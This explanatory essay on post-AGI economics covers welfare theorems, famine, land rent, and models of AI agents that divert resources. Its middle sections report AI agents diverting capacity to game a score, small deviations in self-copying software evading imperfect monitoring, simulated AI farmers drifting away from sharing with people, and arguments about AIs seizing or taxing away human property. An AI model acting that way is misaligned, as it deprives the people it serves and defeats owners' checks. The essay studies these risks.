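Asking a model what it wants has revealed little so far. The Redwood Research essay describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told the plan and offered a choice of rewards. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it completed its task. In the other, it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own. It may have been telling the truth, or it may have thought its developers would disapprove of such preferences.

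None of these results shows whether a model would keep wanting more wealth over time. A model that turns down a coin toss for $10 million might still accumulate money for decades if it could do so safely. To find out, researchers would have to let AI agents keep their earnings for a long time and watch whether they ever stopped trying to earn more.

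## Efficient markets that leave people almost nothing to consume

AI agents that never stop wanting more would compete with people for land, energy and anything else in fixed supply. The market outcome can be efficient, in the economist's sense, and still leave people with too little to live on.

### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem, that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, rests on several conditions, which Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out:

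- There is a market for everything that anyone cares about.
- Every buyer and seller takes prices as given.
- Everyone has well-defined preferences, and some small change to what they have would always make them better off.
- Nobody's actions help or harm others except through prices. Pollution, for example, breaks this condition.

The proof starts by supposing that another way of sharing out the economy's resources would make one agent better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that agent's new goods must cost more than its budget, or it would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought the new goods and spent the money left over on something even better. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one. But competitive firms already produce the most valuable mix of goods they can at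 those prices, so no such allocation exists.

This argument holds for budgets of any size, even if one agent has a trillion dollars and another has one dollar.

The third condition rules out AI agents whose wants have a limit. If such an agent kept land it had no use for while people went hungry, the outcome would be inefficient. If an agent always has a further use for land, the theorem applies, and the outcome is efficient even if people starve.

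### Markets that clear after people starve

Standard models leave out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Trade is voluntary and can't make anyone worse off, so everyone survives with it too. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, call this the "survival assumption" and point out that it is false almost everywhere, because few people could live for long on what they produce themselves. They worked out what happens without it. (A Walrasian equilibrium is a competitive one.)

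The main example is a farming economy. To illustrate with numbers, suppose it has 100 farmers and 200 units of land. Forty farmers own 5 units each, and the other 60 own none. One person can farm 4 units, and each unit yields enough food to keep one person alive for a year.

Farming all the land takes only 50 people. If all 100 offered to work, competition for jobs would push the wage below what a person needs to live on. In equilibrium, a year's work earns exactly one person's food. The 40 landowners and 10 landless workers survive, and the other 50 people starve. Each landowner gets 4.75 units of food. The land produces 200 units in total, twice what all 100 people need to survive.

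This outcome is Pareto efficient, because feeding the other 50 would mean taking food from the landowners. Coles and Hammond prove that both welfare theorems still hold in a much more general economy where some people starve, provided the population is very large and people's needs vary. The starving can't do better by leaving the market and trading among themselves, because they have only their labour and no land to use it on.

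If the same land belonged to 60 farmers instead of 40, they could do all the work themselves, so the wage would fall to zero and the 40 people without land would all starve. AI workers could push an economy towards this outcome because they add labour without adding land. If wages no longer covered food, people with no other income would survive only if they owned enough land to feed themselves.

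The model is static and assumes a sharp cutoff between survival and starvation. In reality, hunger kills gradually, often by making people more vulnerable to disease. Coles and Hammond doubt that a more realistic model would change their conclusions much.

### Famine without a shortage of food

They wrote their paper in honour of the economist Amartya Sen, who had argued that real famines can happen this way. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) starts from what people can lawfully obtain by using what they own, selling it or working for pay. People starve when they cannot obtain enough food in these ways, however much food there is in the country.

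About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Sen estimates that the supply of rice and wheat per person that year was about 9 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice rose from about 14 to 37 rupees per maund (37 kilograms) between December 1942 and August 1943. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers in Calcutta, while rural labourers could no longer afford it. Critics dispute the crop figures and argue that Bengal was short of food. If they are right, Bengal is a weaker example, but people can still starve when food is plentiful if they have nothing to exchange for it.

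Sen also explains why traders may ship food out of a starving region, even without theft or fraud. The market "respects entitlement rather than needs", so when incomes there collapse, food may go to buyers elsewhere who can pay more.

Two of Sen's points bear on AI agents. The first is that one group can go hungry because another has become richer and bid up the price of food. AI agents don't eat, but they could bid up the price of farmland. The second is that the form of a person's income can matter as much as its size. When food prices soar, a labourer who earns a fixed money wage may starve, while an equally poor sharecropper, who receives part of the harvest, still eats. Sen says people have "trade-independent security" if they can produce enough food with what they own, without trading. A peasant with enough land has this security, but a factory owner usually doesn't, and neither would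 someone whose wealth consisted of shares in AI companies.

### Fifty people and a hundred units of land

A simple example shows how this could work with AI agents. The agents own all 100 units of land, each of which can either feed one person or hold a data centre. The 50 people own machines that earn them $60,000 a year.

At first, a unit of land rents for $1,000 a year, and the 50 people can afford 60 units, more than they need. Then the AI agents grow richer and bid the rent up to $6,000. The people still have $60,000 a year, a tenth of the $600,000 now spent on land, so they can rent only 10 units, enough to feed 10 of them.

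People have spent all they have on 10 units, and the AI agents have a use for each of the other 90. No trade could get people an eleventh unit without making an AI agent worse off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient.

In a second version, people own 60 units of land instead of the machines. At the original rent of $1,000 per unit, the land earns $60,000 a year, so people start out as rich as in the first version. After the rent rises, they can still keep 50 units to feed themselves and rent out the other 10.

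| | Land people can use at a rent of $1,000 | At $6,000 | At $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own machines that earn $60,000 a year | 60 units | 10 units | 1 unit |
| People own 60 units of land | 60 units | 60 units | 60 units |

In the second row, the AI agents' other wealth could grow a thousandfold, and the human share of wealth could fall almost to zero, without anyone going hungry. People's survival therefore depends more on whether they own the fixed factor than on their share of all wealth. The same was true in Korinek's example, where people lived mainly on income from land.

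How people divide the land among themselves also matters. Suppose 20 of them own 3 units each and the other 30 own none. The owners need only 20 units for themselves and can rent the remaining 40 to AI agents for $6,000 per unit per year. To feed the other 30 people, the owners would have to give up $180,000 a year in rent.

Owners could also lose their security in ordinary ways. They might sell their land at a very good price and leave their children with none. A tax on the land's market value could force them to rent out more of it. If each unit rents for $6,000 a year and the tax is 20 percent of the rental value, the owners of 60 units would owe $72,000 a year. To pay it, they would have to rent out 12 units, leaving 48 for 50 people. Growing food on the land also takes water and energy, so people would need secure access to those as well.

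### Whether a tiny share would still be a fortune

Bostrom gave a hopeful reply to such worries in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. For example, if output grew a thousandfold while people's share fell from 100 to 1 percent, their income would still grow tenfold. Pueyo (2018) discusses Bostrom's book in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*.

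Pueyo objects that most of the growth might be in things like digital services, while the supply of food stayed limited and other uses competed for the same resources. Food prices would then rise. If food became 100 times as expensive, someone whose income rose tenfold could buy only a tenth as much of it as before. Pueyo points to the role of biofuels in recent famines, when demand for fuel competed with people's need for food.

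Which of them is right depends on how the price of essentials changes relative to people's incomes. Pueyo describes something close to a worst case, in which AI-run firms do whatever makes them grow fastest and governments hardly interfere. He also expects very advanced technology to turn most shortages into shortages of energy, since enough energy makes it possible, for instance, to recover minerals scattered in the environment. If the same became true of food, people would need a secure supply of energy more than farmland.

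Better farming would help as well. In the example with 100 units of land, 10 units could feed all 50 people if AI raised yields fivefold. But AI agents would also find more productive uses for land, which would raise the rent and reduce how much land people could afford.

### When automation raises the price of land

Cheap machine-made goods don't automatically make land expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a fixed amount of land and a fixed amount of a basic resource. Agents can consume the resource directly or turn it into automated goods, which become cheaper as technology improves. The total rent on land is then:

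total rent = (β ÷ γ) × (all of the resource − the part used to make automated goods)

Here β measures how much agents value land, and γ measures how much they value consuming the resource directly. Rent rises only if automated goods use up less of the resource than before, which depends on how much demand for those goods grows once they are cheap.

For example, suppose β equals γ and the economy has 1,000 units of the resource, 600 of which go into automated goods. The table shows what happens when making each of these goods takes a tenth as much of the resource.

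| Quantity of automated goods that agents buy | Resource used to make them | Total rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before the change in cost, at the old cost | 600 | 400 |
| 5 times as many | 300 | 700 |
| 10 times as many | 600 | 400 |
| 15 times as many | 900 | 100 |

With the textbook (logarithmic) preference for automated goods, rent stays the same. If agents tire of these goods faster than this preference implies, they shift spending to land, and rent rises. If they tire more slowly, rent falls.

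AI agents' limited wants can therefore hurt people in this model. The agents would bid the price of land higher if they soon had all the automated goods they wanted than if they always wanted more. But Song's model treats automated goods as requiring no land. Data centres and power stations need land, so a boundless demand for computing would probably make it more expensive.

The model also limits how far prices can rise. Total rent can't exceed 1,000 in this example, because agents have only 1,000 units of the resource to bid with. That limit is two and a half times the starting level, far below the hundredfold rise in the illustration of Pueyo's objection. A larger increase would require the supply of other resources to grow while the amount of land stayed the same, as might happen if AI agents built solar panels in space.

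Song also derives a formula for who gets to use the land, once agents have decided how many automated goods to buy:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

Here δ is the fraction of the remaining budget that everyone spends on land. If people have 10 percent of other purchasing power, they use this much of the 100 units:

| Share of remaining budget spent on land | People own no land | People own 60 units |
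|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 units | 35 units |
| 90 percent | 1 unit | 55 units |

Land ownership has more effect on who can use land when everyone spends a larger share of their budget on it. In the top row, people who own 60 units use only 35 and rent out the rest to buy other things, because Song's agents have no minimum need for food. If they did need a minimum amount of food, they would keep at least 50 units.

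Owning computer chips might not protect people as well as owning land does. In one of Song's simulations, the supply of chips is fixed but technology keeps getting more out of each one, and the income from owning them falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, chips put a hard limit on how much the economy can produce, and the income from owning them rises from 446 to 607. An investor would have to know which case applied.

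### The second welfare theorem as a remedy

The second welfare theorem suggests a remedy that keeps the advantages of markets. Under certain conditions, redistribution followed by trade can lead to any Pareto efficient outcome, so a government could choose one in which everyone has enough to eat.

In the land example, people have $60,000 and would need $300,000 to rent 50 units at $6,000 each. A government could take $240,000 a year from the AI agents and give it to people. If the AI agents cut their spending on land by the same amount, the rent would stay at $6,000, and each side would get 50 units. The government could instead transfer the land itself.

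The payments have to be "lump-sum", meaning that neither payers nor recipients can change the amount by behaving differently. A tax on each AI agent's earnings isn't lump-sum, because the agent can pay less by earning less.

Other conditions are that agents do not prefer extremes to a mixture of them, and that firms do not gain from producing on a larger scale. AI fits the second condition badly, because a model may cost billions of dollars to train and almost nothing to copy. The need to survive can conflict with the first. Half the food a person needs may not keep them alive, so two hungry people might rather toss a coin for one full ration than split it. Coles and Hammond get around this by assuming a very large population, in which one person more or less makes no noticeable difference.

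In their farming economy, either kind of transfer saves everyone. If each of the 100 farmers received 2 units of land, they could all feed themselves. A 50 percent tax on income from land would also pay for one unit of food per person. But a food subsidy would save nobody. The land can't produce more food, so the price sellers receive rises by the full amount of the subsidy, buyers pay as much as before, and the taxes that fund the subsidy cancel the sellers' gain. This result depends on their assumption that farmers always use land and labour in the same proportions.

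Giving people food may also help them more than paying them to work. McGregor (1998), in *Famine*, models a famine in which people lose their food stocks and wages drop below what they need to survive. In that model, handing out food is more effective than public works.

The theorem assumes that someone can make the owners pay. If AI agents owned most of the economy, that might be the hardest condition to meet.

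### Whose wants count

Both theorems depend on whose wants the modeller counts, and Perrier's paper on the first theorem makes that choice explicit. It puts each AI system into one of four categories:

- A tool has no welfare.
- A delegate acts for someone else and has no welfare of its own in the comparison.
- An agent counts because it makes its own economic decisions.
- A welfare subject counts on moral grounds, for example because it is conscious.

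Perrier points out that whether an allocation is efficient can depend on whose wants count. In the land example, people use 10 units and AI agents use 90. This is efficient if the AI agents' wants count. If they don't, it is extremely wasteful, because moving 40 units to people would save 40 lives and make nobody who counts worse off. Prices, trades and ownership are the same in both cases.

In the second case, the market is perfectly competitive but the outcome is inefficient, which is a problem for the first welfare theorem. Perrier's version of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that technology fixes what tools use, so no other allocation could give their land to people. But an AI system that owned land and chose what to do with it would not be a tool in this sense, even if it felt nothing. The usual case for leaving things to the market is therefore considerably weaker if AI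 agents own and consume a great deal but have no welfare. Perrier's version also requires, among other things, that no AI system manipulates people's preferences without paying for the effect or being subject to rules about it.

A companion paper on the second theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), gives each agent a welfare weight between 0 and 1, but Pareto efficiency depends only on whether that weight is above zero. A transfer that makes an AI agent with a weight of 0.001 worse off is therefore not a Pareto improvement, just as if it had made a person worse off. Adding up welfare could justify making a data centre slightly smaller to save a person's life, but neither theorem makes that kind of comparison.

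The companion paper lists seven conditions that the standard proof of the second theorem needs in an economy with superintelligent AI. One is that suitable prices exist at all. The others are about what a government would have to settle or control:

- It must be clear which AI systems count. Otherwise, nobody can say which outcome the transfers should lead to.
- The government must grant some rights directly, because no amount of money can replace them. A right not to be altered against one's will might be an example.
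- If an AI system's preferences change with the situation, there must be a stable rule for which of them count.
- No one may manipulate other agents' preferences between the transfer and the trading that follows. If an AI system persuaded people to give up their new land for something they would not otherwise have wanted, the transfer would not have its intended effect.
- Copying, merging and self-modification must be irrelevant to the outcome, priced, or subject to rules. If every AI agent that counts could make ten copies of itself after the government had worked out the transfers, the calculation would be out of date.
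- Authorities must be able to check that the outcome is the one they intended.

These conditions are demanding, and current AI already seems to violate the one about stable preferences, if the studies that found inconsistent answers are right. But Perrier shows only that the usual proof requires them, and leaves open whether prices and transfers could reach the same outcome another way. The conditions are also for a more ambitious goal than keeping people alive. To feed 50 people, a government would need 50 units of land that the AI agents could not take or buy, but it would not need to know what the agents want or whether they are conscious.

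## Whether market prices keep AI agents working for people

People could own every machine in an economy and still have little to consume if the AI systems that run the machines divert resources to their own goals. Owners lose money when this happens, so they have a reason to pay less for systems that divert resources. Researchers have recently modeled whether these lower prices are enough to keep AI agents working for people.

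### An economy of self-copying machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy with hardware, electricity and consumption goods. People own all the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one round of production. The machine's output can become new machines or goods for people.

To illustrate, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives e units of it produces 4e ÷ (1 + e) units of output:

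| Machines | Electricity per machine | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one replacement and one consumption good.

In Ely and Szentes's model, each machine's software splits its output according to a single number, h. The first h units become new machines with the same software, and anything left over becomes consumption goods. People decide only how much electricity each machine gets. Software with an h of 1 is best for people.

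Now suppose an error gives a few machines an h of 1.05. With one unit of electricity, each makes 1.05 copies of itself and only 0.95 consumption goods. Whether this software spreads depends on what buyers can observe.

### When buyers can read the software

In the efficient outcome, a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good all cost the same, say $1. A firm spends $2 on a machine and electricity, sells a new machine and a consumption good for $2, and breaks even.

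If buyers can read the software, faulty machines can have their own price. If that price is zero, a firm that runs a faulty machine earns $0.95 from consumption goods and pays $1 for electricity. The firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the faulty software dies out.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers also paid $1 for faulty machines, a firm could break even by selling 1.05 copies and 0.95 goods for $2 in total, and the faulty software would spread. Ely and Szentes prove only that at least one set of market-clearing prices keeps the efficient outcome stable.

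### When buyers cannot tell machines apart

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The faulty ones then increase by 5 percent in each generation, while the others only replace themselves. If one machine in a thousand is faulty at the start and prices stay the same, the faulty machines would equal the others in number after about 140 generations.

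The only stable outcome is the one in the last row of the table, where 300 machines use all their output to make copies. No other software can multiply faster, and any that made goods for people would leave fewer copies and disappear. People still own all the firms and the electricity, but they earn nothing from this property because machines and electricity both have a price of zero. All output is reinvested, as in von Neumann's economy, but here the fixed supply of electricity prevents growth.

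### Why small deviations escape the penalty

The main result concerns buyers who can measure a machine's behaviour, but not perfectly. They see a reading that equals the number of copies the machine made plus a random error. Suppose buyers scrap all of a machine's copies whenever the reading is too high to have come from a sound machine. Then:

growth per generation = h × chance that the reading looks normal

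The table shows what this means if the error is never larger than 0.1 and large errors are rarer than small ones.

| Copies per machine | Chance of being caught | Change in number per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | +0.4% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 13% | −8% |
| 1.10 | 50% | −45% |

Halving the size of a deviation halves the machine's advantage in copying but cuts its chance of being caught to a quarter. A small enough deviation therefore always spreads. Ely and Szentes show that this holds for any imperfect readings, however precise. The only stable outcome is again the one in which people consume nothing.

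More precise readings would still make deviations spread much more slowly. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-spreading deviation would gain 0.005 percent per generation instead of 0.5 percent. Starting from one machine in a thousand, it would need about 140,000 generations to make up half of all machines, instead of 1,400. Ely and Szentes don't model how the economy would move from one outcome to the other, so their result is not a forecast of when consumption would fall.

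The result also requires the largest errors to be the rarest. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching a machine that made 1.01 copies, and its software would die out.

Ely (2025) presented the model in a lecture at Oxford, and a revised version of the paper followed in December 2025.

### Testing the assumptions

Ely and Szentes assume that no regulator intervenes. In the example, a sound machine can produce any reading up to 1.1, and buyers expect all machines to be sound, so they have no reason to pay less for one with a reading of 1.09. But a regulator could require firms to scrap the copies of any machine with a reading above 1.09. This would destroy only 0.5 percent of the copies that sound machines make, and every kind of faulty software would then multiply more slowly than sound software. The rule would therefore prevent the catastrophe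 in this example, provided that AI systems can't falsify the readings.

The model also assumes that people can't rewrite the software. In the outcome where people consume nothing, electricity is free. Anyone who could build a sound machine could give it 9 units of electricity and get 3.6 units of output, enough for a replacement and 2.6 consumption goods. That would be very profitable in an economy that otherwise produces no consumption goods. The outcome therefore lasts only if people can't build such a machine or can't recognise one.

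Developers choose which AI systems to train and release. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can plan ahead and need not favour selfish traits. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They see more danger if AI systems reproduce without human supervision. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher have since sided with them.

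Inheritance is also less direct today than in the model, where each machine loads its own software onto the machines it builds. Ely and Szentes mention using AI to train other AI as a present-day equivalent. Computers can easily check whether a copy is exact, so small changes would more likely come from retraining or rewriting than from copying errors. Retraining can also cause large changes, which are easier to detect.

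Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests three changes to Ely and Szentes's model. The first is to let costs rise as production expands, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That might not help much, since the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines and faulty software only has to spread faster than other software. The second is to let machines gain at the expense of other machines instead of people. The third is to offer machines contracts that reward good behaviour. These contracts would have no effect in the model, where software follows a fixed rule whatever the reward, but they might influence an agent that weighs one goal against another.

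### An agent that weighs profit against a score

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models such an agent. Each firm owns a certain amount of computing capacity and hands it over to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to a task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without writing the software the firm needs. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises:

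expected share of profit that survives × profit + ψ × log(1 + diverted capacity ÷ b₀)

Here ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly additional diversion becomes less rewarding. The agent also cares about the firm's profit, perhaps because profits pay for its computing.

Market prices influence the agent because it cares about profit. If all agents divert capacity, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents would lose more profit by diverting more capacity.

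In Pinter's main example, if agents divert half of all capacity, output and wages fall by 13 percent, and an extra unit of useful AI work becomes 74 percent more valuable. Scarcity alone would make it 59 percent more valuable, even if wages stayed the same. So the fall in wages accounts for only a small part of the restraint in this example.

An agent with the wrong goals might therefore not act on them. If it cares little enough about the score, it would lose more in profit by diverting even the first unit than it would gain.

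Workers are essential to production in Pinter's model, but market prices can still limit diversion after a good deal of automation. In another example, AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 percent. Wages fall by 11 percent, but diversion also falls, from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Diversion falls because the remaining useful AI work pays more to begin with, even though further diversion now raises its value by a smaller percentage.

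### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion can also harm other firms, for example when an AI agent breaks into their systems. Pinter assumes that more diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's income. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. As a common loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced scores by the same proportion as profits.

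It can also make expectations fulfil themselves. If agents expect little diversion, they expect profits to survive and so do useful work. If they expect a great deal of diversion, they see little point in earning profits that will probably be lost. In Pinter's main example, where a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, the same economy has three possible equilibria:

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | Chance of a common loss | Average human consumption, compared with no diversion |
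|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 16% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 1.5% |

The middle equilibrium, at 35 percent diversion, is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than that, they would divert more than they expected, and diversion would rise towards 87 percent if they then revised their expectations. If they expected slightly less, it would fall towards 3 percent.

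The human consumption share is 100 percent in every row, because the diverted capacity produces only scores.

### When firms install too much AI

Pinter finds that firms tend to install too much AI capacity in a one-sector economy. When all of them expand, wages rise, and agents divert more because useful work is less profitable. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages more diversion. No firm takes these effects into account because each is too small to cause them alone. In one illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with 0.86.

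An economy with two sectors can have the opposite problem, with too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose AI agents that make software divert much of their capacity from useful work, while those that make devices divert very little. Adding AI capacity to the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents divert less. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second, and people would gain from slightly more capacity in the second. The same was true in 25 of 27 variants that changed how much weight agents put on their scores.

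A charge on AI capacity can therefore help or harm people, depending on which sector pays it. A small charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 variants. In the main two-sector example, a charge equal to 10 percent of the average cost of an extra unit of capacity benefited people as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption would.

Owners can also pay for checks on their agents, such as hidden tests. More checking doesn't always help, because if every firm checks more, useful production expands, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. But moving a little money from AI capacity to checks helps, at least in the one-sector economy, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful work.

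Pinter also considers a single AI provider that controls the agents of many firms. Such a provider would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, and that it increases their risk of a common loss, which discourages it. Either effect can be stronger.

### Values supplied by AI models

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy. To get a rough idea, Pinter asked four AI models (Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to suggest values. Each gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year.

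In their central estimates, agents would divert 1 to 6.5 percent of capacity if there were no common risk. If agents diverted 10 percent, the chance of a common loss would be 0.5 to 2.5 percent, and people would keep 80 to 90 percent of their income after such a loss. With these values, the model has only one equilibrium, in which agents divert 1 to 6.6 percent of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

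Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion is largely an input to this exercise. The exercise shows that the shared risk adds little if the suggested values are right, but AI models' guesses about AI behaviour are weak evidence for those values. The AI models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply a 68 and an 83 percent chance of a common loss. Pinter also produced three equilibria by combining values within the ranges given in one response.

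### AI agents that police one another

If owners can't observe or control AI agents, other agents might be able to. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a population of AI farmers that grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to make beer. People write the farmers' initial principles but have no control afterwards. Each farmer sends part of its beer to people and uses the rest to take over farms that become vacant, so farmers that give less to people spread faster.

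Farmers who share unconditionally soon lose out to selfish ones. They could refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, but a farmer who shares and trades with everybody then does at least as well as one who enforces the rule. Enforcement can therefore disappear, and sharing can disappear after it. A stricter rule also excludes farmers who fail to enforce it. Chassang proves that a population with this rule resists a small number of deviants, because the deviants can trade only with each other.

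The stricter rule fails when new deviants keep appearing. Enforcers who give half their beer to people have less to invest, so selfish farmers grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten farmers would consist of enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run.

Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" rule: farmers share with people and exclude others only while enough of the population follows the same rule. Pragmatic farmers who would give half their beer to people should start sharing only when they make up at least two thirds of the population. If mutations are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers would then be entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

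He also tested versions of these rules with AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and the agents revised their written principles after every round. All farmers in a simulation started with the same principles. One was to give people at least half their beer, though the pragmatic rule lowered this minimum to 30 percent if the trading partner had not committed to sharing.

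| Initial rule for trading | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with everyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce the rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The stricter rule raised the share that people received but hardly changed the amount, because the farmers turned down so many trades. The pragmatic rule did best, but sharing still declined. With the first three rules, it had fallen to about 6 percent by the last 20 rounds. Few farmers became openly selfish, but as they revised their principles, notes about seeds and growth gradually weakened or replaced the commitment to people.

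The method works only if farmers can read each other's principles before trading, much as Ely and Szentes's efficient outcome requires that buyers can read software. Chassang also notes that the method can't work if a few large producers no longer need to trade with others.

### Changing goals and changing choices

Pinter's more hopeful results depend on the AI agents' goals staying fixed, so that prices affect only how much the agents choose to divert. In the models of Ely and Szentes and of Chassang, the goals or rules change because systems that put more into their own expansion leave more copies. Pinter's assumption fits a short period in which firms use the same AI models, while the other two models are more relevant over many generations of AI that people supervise poorly.

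Together, the two approaches suggest that a slow change in goals could have sudden effects. In Pinter's main example, agents who expect no diversion divert nothing as long as ψ is at most 0.020. If ψ gradually rose to 0.0272, diversion would rise to about 15 percent of capacity. Beyond that point, the low-diversion equilibrium disappears, and diversion would jump to about 90 percent. The chance of a common loss would already be just over half before the jump, so people might have some warning.

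## Whether human property claims would hold

Nearly all the models so far assume, as economists usually do, that people keep what they own until they sell or spend it. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes even the possibility of imperfectly enforced property as a significant departure from traditional economics. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property, take over all physical capital and set people's incomes as it liked, possibly at zero. The policies they study would then be irrelevant, so they assume this doesn't happen.

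### What a property title rests on

Kulveit points out that owning something often means that a state or a company has a database record of it. The record matters only if the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian and colonial governments have often taken private property, so an economist who assumes secure property is also making an assumption about who governs.

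Suppose someone owns shares in a company where AI agents run the factories and manage the accounts. To collect a dividend, she needs the company to pay or a court to make it pay. If the court also relies on AI systems to check the accounts and carry out its orders, her shares have value only if those systems cooperate. Kulveit expects people's sources of influence to disappear together. Once people have almost no capital or ability to use force, their threats stop working and they lose control of the state too.

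In the debate over Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that economists were treating human legal titles like laws of physics. He compared this to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The forum post *On owning galaxies* similarly argues that it shows a lack of imagination to think today's AI shares will one day entitle people to galaxies.

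These objections show that property titles need someone to enforce them, but that is already true today. Many rich people who couldn't defend their property alone keep it because others have reasons to protect it. AI agents might have such reasons too.

### Why AI owners might fear a precedent

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Guive thinks they hold back mainly because taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property everywhere, and anyone who feared being next would stop working and investing.

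AI agents with property of their own would face the same problem, because if they seized everything people owned, a stronger group might later do the same to any of them. This argument applies even if people produce nothing and live off their property, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's game, peace depends on trade with people. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that property rights would protect AI systems from one another, and that AI enforcers could act as fast as AI thieves.

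Guive's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. But they did this to almost everyone, and during a civil war, which is different from taking property from one group while others keep theirs. The United States did the latter under President Andrew Jackson, when it stripped the Cherokees of land that treaties had guaranteed them. Guive argues that this harmed the United States because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. The precedent argument would also predict that the settlers' own property became much less secure, but that doesn't seem to have happened.

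Guive accepts that the argument fails in three situations:

- One AI is so far ahead that it doesn't need any other owners.
- AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property rights to avoid conflict with each other.
- AI systems protect property only for AI systems.

Guive gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of the rapid software self-improvement that could produce the first situation. The second is doubtful because neural networks are hard to inspect, so AI systems would struggle to prove that they will keep their promises. The third is harder to dismiss, since an AI agent can easily tell people from AI systems. Guive replies that alliances of people and AI systems could form just as naturally, especially if AI develops gradually inside organisations that include both. Denying AI systems rights would make them more likely to see people as a common enemy.

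### Voting people's holdings away

A forum writer who posts as Roko makes a similar argument. Once machines are fully in control, he expects them to keep people in comfortable retirement because this strengthens the machines' own property rights. One reader doubted that 8 trillion AIs who do all the work would allow this for 8 billion people who do none. The reader argued that the AIs could vote for taxes on land or atoms that people couldn't afford. A land tax might, for example, reflect the fact that the reader's flat has room for several hundred server racks.

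Such a tax wouldn't have to be extreme. In the land example from the section on efficient markets, a tax of 20 percent of the rental value left 50 people with slightly too little land to feed themselves. AI landowners would pay the same rate, but they might not see the tax as a threat, because as a group they could get the money back through public spending on things they want.

Roko replied that others could later do the same to the AIs who voted for the tax. A group doesn't always take what it could. Americans, for example, leave the Amish alone. He expects strong property rights where future shifts in power are uncertain and owners either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The reader thought this argument relied on many unstated assumptions, and that people might die if any of them were wrong.

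The reader also compared people in such an economy to the retired today. Young people could gain from a law to kill the retired and share out their savings. They don't pass one because they want to retire one day, care about their parents and would find it hard to organise themselves. Only the difficulty of organising might restrain AIs, and the reader expected them to overcome it.

The first reason might also apply to AIs. An AI agent that expects newer models to outcompete it is much like a young worker who will grow old, so it might want a law that protects owners who are no longer useful. But it could instead support a law that protects only obsolete AI systems.

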